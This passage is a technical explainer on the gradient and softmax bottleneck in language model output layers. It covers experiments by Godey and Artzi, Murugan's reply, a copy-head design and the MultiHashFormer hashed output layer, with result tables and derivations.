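A high rank is a poor measure of how much is left to learn. A model that gave each of these continuations a probability of 0.999 would still have a gradient table of rank n, though its entries would be tiny. Godey and Artzi therefore also measured the singular values. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient, but reaching 99.9% took up to 30,000 directions on a batch of 500,000 tokens.

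### How much of the gradient reaches the hidden state

They then measured the length of the part of g that Wᵀ maps to zero, as a share of the length of g. On 10,000 web documents, the share was about 95% to 99% in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. It fell as d grew relative to V and hardly changed during the training of OLMo-2-1B.

If the lost part of g has 95% of g's length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²) = 31% of it, not 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. If the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. This agrees with the cosines between g and the surviving part, which were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

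Godey and Artzi report in *Gradient Bottleneck* that the learned W in their released models keeps about as much of the gradient as a random projection of the same rank would. On average, projecting a vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace keeps d/V of its squared length. For d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, that is 3.2% of the squared length, or 18% of the length. The best projection of the same rank would keep much more, since a few directions hold most of the gradient.

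The part of the gradient that survives the narrow output layer also pushes up tokens other than the target. In GPT-2 models given the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907.", the gradient for the target "Wayne" also pushed up tokens such as "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". For "1907", it pushed up nearby years and the unrelated fragment "metry". A push along a single unembedding vector couples tokens in the same way.

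Some of the gradient that the layer removes is noise. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. Whichever token comes next, the logit gradient is −0.5 for that token and 0.5 for the other, with a length of 0.71. These gradients cancel on average, so the model has nothing to learn from them, but they still count towards the length that Godey and Artzi measured.

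### Eight models with the same layers

To measure the effect on training, they built eight six-layer models with a hidden size of 4,096 that differed only in the output layer. They replaced W with a product AB, where A is a V × r matrix and B is an r × 4,096 matrix, and varied the rank r from 32 to 4,096. Each model had about 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and trained on 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

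| Rank r | Average accuracy on six tests (%) | LAMBADA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.03 | 406.56 |
| 64 | 45.18 | 129.72 |
| 128 | 46.27 | 73.17 |
| 256 | 49.07 | 47.94 |
| 512 | 49.23 | 43.29 |
| 1,024 | 50.37 | 38.06 |
| 2,048 | 50.51 | 37.58 |
| 4,096 | 50.77 | 37.27 |

The model with r = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with r = 32 after only 700 million tokens, 16 times as fast. But no developer would give a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens an output layer of rank 32. Raising the rank from 32 to 1,024 added 8.3 points of accuracy, and raising it further to 4,096 added 0.4, but the validation losses still differed clearly between ranks, up to the highest.

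The experiment holds the layers below constant but changes the set of distributions the model can produce. A model with r = 32 has a log-probability matrix of rank at most 33, so it would predict worse even if its gradients were perfect. This problem remains even though two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely one, because the loss depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that occur.

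### A language of repeated symbols

To try to rule out limited expressiveness as the cause, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language called SpamLang. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to repeat the previous token, which is possible even with d = 2. They trained transformers with d = 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models learned the task easily with small vocabularies. As V grew, training became more sensitive to the learning rate, and at the largest sizes no learning rate they tried worked. Some models repeated the symbol for a few steps and then drifted to others.

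In a reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) objects to how the data was counted, because the roughly 300 occurrences of each symbol come from very few sequences. With V = 131,072, the model sees 41,000,000 / (64 × 131,072) ≈ 4.9 sequences per symbol.

Murugan tested whether repetitions help by training a model with only an input and an output matrix to learn a fixed random partner for each symbol. With four sequences per symbol, the loss was 4.45 for sequences of both length 1 and length 64. With the total number of training positions fixed, accuracy was 100% with 128 sequences of length 1 per symbol and 27% with two sequences of length 64. The number of separate sequences is therefore a plausible cause of the failure. But random partners are harder to learn than SpamLang, where a transformer could learn the single rule "repeat the last token" and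 apply it to symbols it has rarely seen. Murugan's test does not explain why the transformers failed to learn that rule.

### Whether the lost part could have helped

The remainder of g is no use to h while W stays fixed. If h changes by Δh, the logits change by WΔh, and the loss changes to first order by

g · WΔh = (Wᵀg) · Δh

The remainder contributes zero to this product for every possible Δh. Backpropagation gives h the exact gradient of the loss, so no other small step of the same length in h would lower the loss faster than a step against that gradient. Godey and Artzi found that changing the logits directly along −g lowered the loss far more than an equally large change made through h. But −g is by definition the best direction for a small step, and no network can change the logits separately in each context.

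The gradient with respect to W is g hᵀ, which uses all of g, so each token's row changes in proportion to that token's own error. Murugan removed the part of g that Godey and Artzi describe as destroyed from the updates of W in a small model that predicts text byte by byte. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase in any test on that model. This part of g is therefore important for training W, and through W it affects later gradients on h.

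To separate a low-rank W's effect on learning from its effect on what the model can express, Murugan changed only the backward pass. The models computed logits with the full W and updated it as usual, but the layers below received a gradient computed from a low-rank version of W. The comparison models used a low-rank W in both the forward and backward passes, as in the experiment with eight models. The table gives the increase in validation loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

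| Model | Rank kept | Backward pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Reducing the rank of the gradient harms learning, but reducing the rank in both the forward and backward passes harmed the models more in every case. In the larger model, reducing the gradient's rank alone accounts for about a third of the damage. The slower training of Godey and Artzi's narrow models therefore probably comes from both effects. The table does not measure the effect of losing the part of g that an ordinary output layer loses, because the experiment removed directions that normally reach h.

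Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens. Its loss of 5.97 is still close to that of a model that has learned little beyond word frequencies. The proportions could be different in a model with billions of parameters. Murugan also found that adding up to 3,840 output classes that were never correct did not raise the loss. This test is weak because a model soon gives such classes almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to the logit gradient.

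Both sides of the dispute have tried and failed to correct the gradient. Godey and Artzi pushed W towards orthogonal columns, added a loss for misaligned updates, and replaced Wᵀ in the backward pass with another matrix, but all three changes slowed training. Murugan tried several extra routes for the remainder, and none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate.

### Why a mixture of softmaxes does not widen the path

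Mixtures of softmaxes and learned output curves raise the rank of the log-probability matrix, but the gradient on h still has only d numbers. For any function that turns h into logits, this gradient is g multiplied by the function's V × d matrix of derivatives, whose rank is at most d. Godey and Artzi conclude that these older fixes do not remove the gradient bottleneck.

Counting dimensions does not determine which directions are lost. With a single softmax, W is the same in every context, so the same directions are always lost. In a mixture, the matrix of derivatives depends on the context, so the lost directions vary. Whether this variation helps training is an open question.

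### Copying from the context

Seven months after their first paper, Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposed an output layer with a second route that exploits repetition in text. In their training corpus, about 60% of tokens have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

The model keeps its ordinary output layer and adds a copy head, which points at an earlier position and proposes the token found there. At position t, the head computes a query q = W_Q h_t, and for every position i up to t a key k_i = W_K h_i. It then applies a softmax to the scores k_i·q/√d, which gives each position a weight α_i. A token's copy probability is the sum of the weights of the positions where it occurs:

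P_copy(y) = Σ α_i over all positions i that hold token y

Tokens absent from the context get a copy probability of zero. The final prediction mixes the two distributions:

P(y) = (1 − λ) P_out(y) + λ P_copy(y), where λ = c(1 − s)

P_out is the ordinary softmax. The gate c is the probability the output layer assigns to a special copy entry, which is never a correct answer. The weight the copy head places on a "sink", an extra option for when no earlier position is suitable, is s. The model is trained with the usual loss and learns when to copy without labels.

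The new route is wider because the keys form a matrix with one row per position instead of one per token. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary output layer lost more than 99% of the gradient's length, while the copy head kept up to 85% at early positions. The older pointer networks copy in a similar way, and Godey and Artzi present the better gradient as their main contribution.

They compared models with and without the copy head, using the same training settings. Some models could attend to the whole context, and others only to the last 256 tokens in each layer.

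| | Whole context, ordinary | Whole context, copy head | Last 256, ordinary | Last 256, copy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 135 million parameters | 16.33 | 15.83 | 16.89 | 16.02 |
| Perplexity, 1.7 billion parameters | 9.17 | 9.06 | 9.65 | 9.24 |
| Average accuracy, 1.7 billion (%) | 62.45 | 63.06 | 61.63 | 62.48 |
| Average after fine-tuning (%) | 24.2 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 24.0 |
| Finding a hidden number in long text (%) | 49.7 | 54.8 | 14.3 | 99.4 |

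The first row averages three runs, which differed by only a few hundredths. In the largest model that attends to the whole context, the gain in perplexity means about 1.2% more probability on the correct token. The gains are much larger in models that otherwise could not attend far enough back, but part of that improvement comes from the copy head giving them access to distant text, rather than from better gradients.

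The head adds little overhead. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it increases the parameter count by 0.5% and slows training by about 3%. Generating a token takes 1% to 4% longer, and the stored keys take up 2% as much memory as the model's attention cache.

### Where the gain comes from

Godey and Artzi tested their explanation by stopping the copy head's gradient from reaching the layers below. The copy head still worked and still trained its own matrices, but the improvement in loss fell from 0.031 to 0.008 nats. So about three quarters of the gain depends on training the rest of the network through the copy head. The result does not show that the head helps by making up for what W loses, because the blocked gradient would also have taught the network to produce hidden states that make good queries and keys. Without that gradient, the model used the copy head much less.

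In another test, they trained models on bytes, with V = 257 and d = 576, so no bottleneck could occur. The copy head gave no gain (0.692 nats per byte, against 0.691 without it). Like the 2017 character test of mixtures of softmaxes, this does not exclude other explanations, because copying a whole rare name in one step saves a model more work than copying one letter.

The copy head also solved SpamLang with every vocabulary up to about 512,000 symbols, where the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. This result is expected under either explanation of the original failure, because pointing at an earlier position is the same skill for every symbol and requires neither a good gradient through W nor many sequences for each symbol.

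The mixture keeps part of the log-linear form. If neither a nor b occurs in the context, P_copy is zero for both, the factor 1 − λ cancels, and the log-odds are still h·(w_a − w_b). If a occurs in the context and b does not, the odds are

P(a)/P(b) = exp(h·(w_a − w_b)) + λ P_copy(a) / [(1 − λ) P_out(b)]

and no fixed direction gives their logarithm. The rank limit no longer applies either. The four-token model cannot give 0.4 to king and woman and 0.1 to queen and man. With a copy head it can, as long as king and woman are in the context, as they are in Chang and McCallum's sentence about the jester. At h = (0, 0) the ordinary softmax gives every token 0.25. If the copy head gives king and woman 0.5 each and λ is 0.6, king and woman get 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the other two get 0.1.

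### Several codes for each token

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) removes the separate unembedding vector for each token. Instead, it assigns each token a short list of codes, computed by hash functions that each map tokens to a fixed number of buckets, B. With four functions and 16,384 buckets each, "cat" might have the codes 12, 40, 56 and 9,071. Two tokens can share one code but never the whole list.

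The output layer predicts the codes with four softmaxes, and the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its codes. Write u_{i,y} for the vector of the bucket that holds token y under function i. The first softmax uses c_1 = h as its state, and each later one uses an updated state:

log P(y) = c_1·u_{1,y} + c_2·u_{2,y} + c_3·u_{3,y} + c_4·u_{4,y} − (a term shared by all tokens)

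c_{i+1} = c_i + A_i s_i

where A_i is a fixed matrix and s_i is a list of 64 numbers that a small network computes from c_i and the i-th softmax. When generating text, the model divides by the total probability of the real tokens, because most combinations of codes belong to no token.

Xue and colleagues attribute the model's good results mainly to a weaker softmax bottleneck. They state that four functions raise the limit on the rank from d to 4d, which is 8,192 in their models with d = 2,048. Their own formulas give a much lower limit. Substituting the updates into the first equation shows that every token's log-probability is linear in h, s_1, s_2 and s_3, apart from the shared term. These four vectors contain 2,048 + 3 × 64 = 2,240 numbers, and the shared term adds at most one to the rank, so the log-probability matrix has rank at most 2,241. The limit for an ordinary output layer is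 2,049.

The model is therefore still log-linear, but in a slightly longer state. The log-odds between two tokens are the dot product of h and a fixed difference vector, as before, plus a correction that depends nonlinearly on h through the 192 extra numbers. Each token's fixed vector is the sum of its four bucket vectors, each of which it shares with other tokens. The gradient on h still has d numbers, so Godey and Artzi's argument applies to this design too.

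Xue and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with a vocabulary of about 32,000:

| Model | Weights in the token vectors | LAMBADA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ordinary | 65 million | 30.41 | 38.99 | 69.90 |
| 1 billion, ordinary, two more layers | 65 million | 30.66 | 39.85 | 72.10 |
| 1 billion, three hash functions | 65 million | 35.78 | 40.45 | 68.30 |
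| 1 billion, four hash functions | 138 million | 35.34 | 41.32 | 70.20 |
| 3 billion, ordinary | 65 million | 28.64 | 39.65 | 64.80 |
| 3 billion, four hash functions | 138 million | 37.26 | 42.89 | 70.60 |

The hash models did better on most of ten tests at these sizes, with the largest gain on LAMBADA. At 100 million parameters, neither design was clearly ahead. Each result at the larger sizes comes from a single run. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model also scored lower than the 1-billion-parameter one on LAMBADA and SciQ, which suggests that its training settings were a poor fit. The hash design changes the input vectors as well as the output layer, so the gains may not come from the output layer.

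The hash model was nearly as fast as the ordinary model, taking 97.4 milliseconds per LAMBADA example against 96.4. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the version with four hash functions has more weights in its token vectors than the ordinary model, but that number stays fixed as the vocabulary grows. Xue and colleagues added about 15,000 tokens for Arabic, Chinese and Hindi without adding any weights, while the ordinary model needed another 31 million. After further training, the hash models did better than the ordinary ones on 12 of 22 multilingual tests at 1 billion parameters and on 13 at 3 billion.
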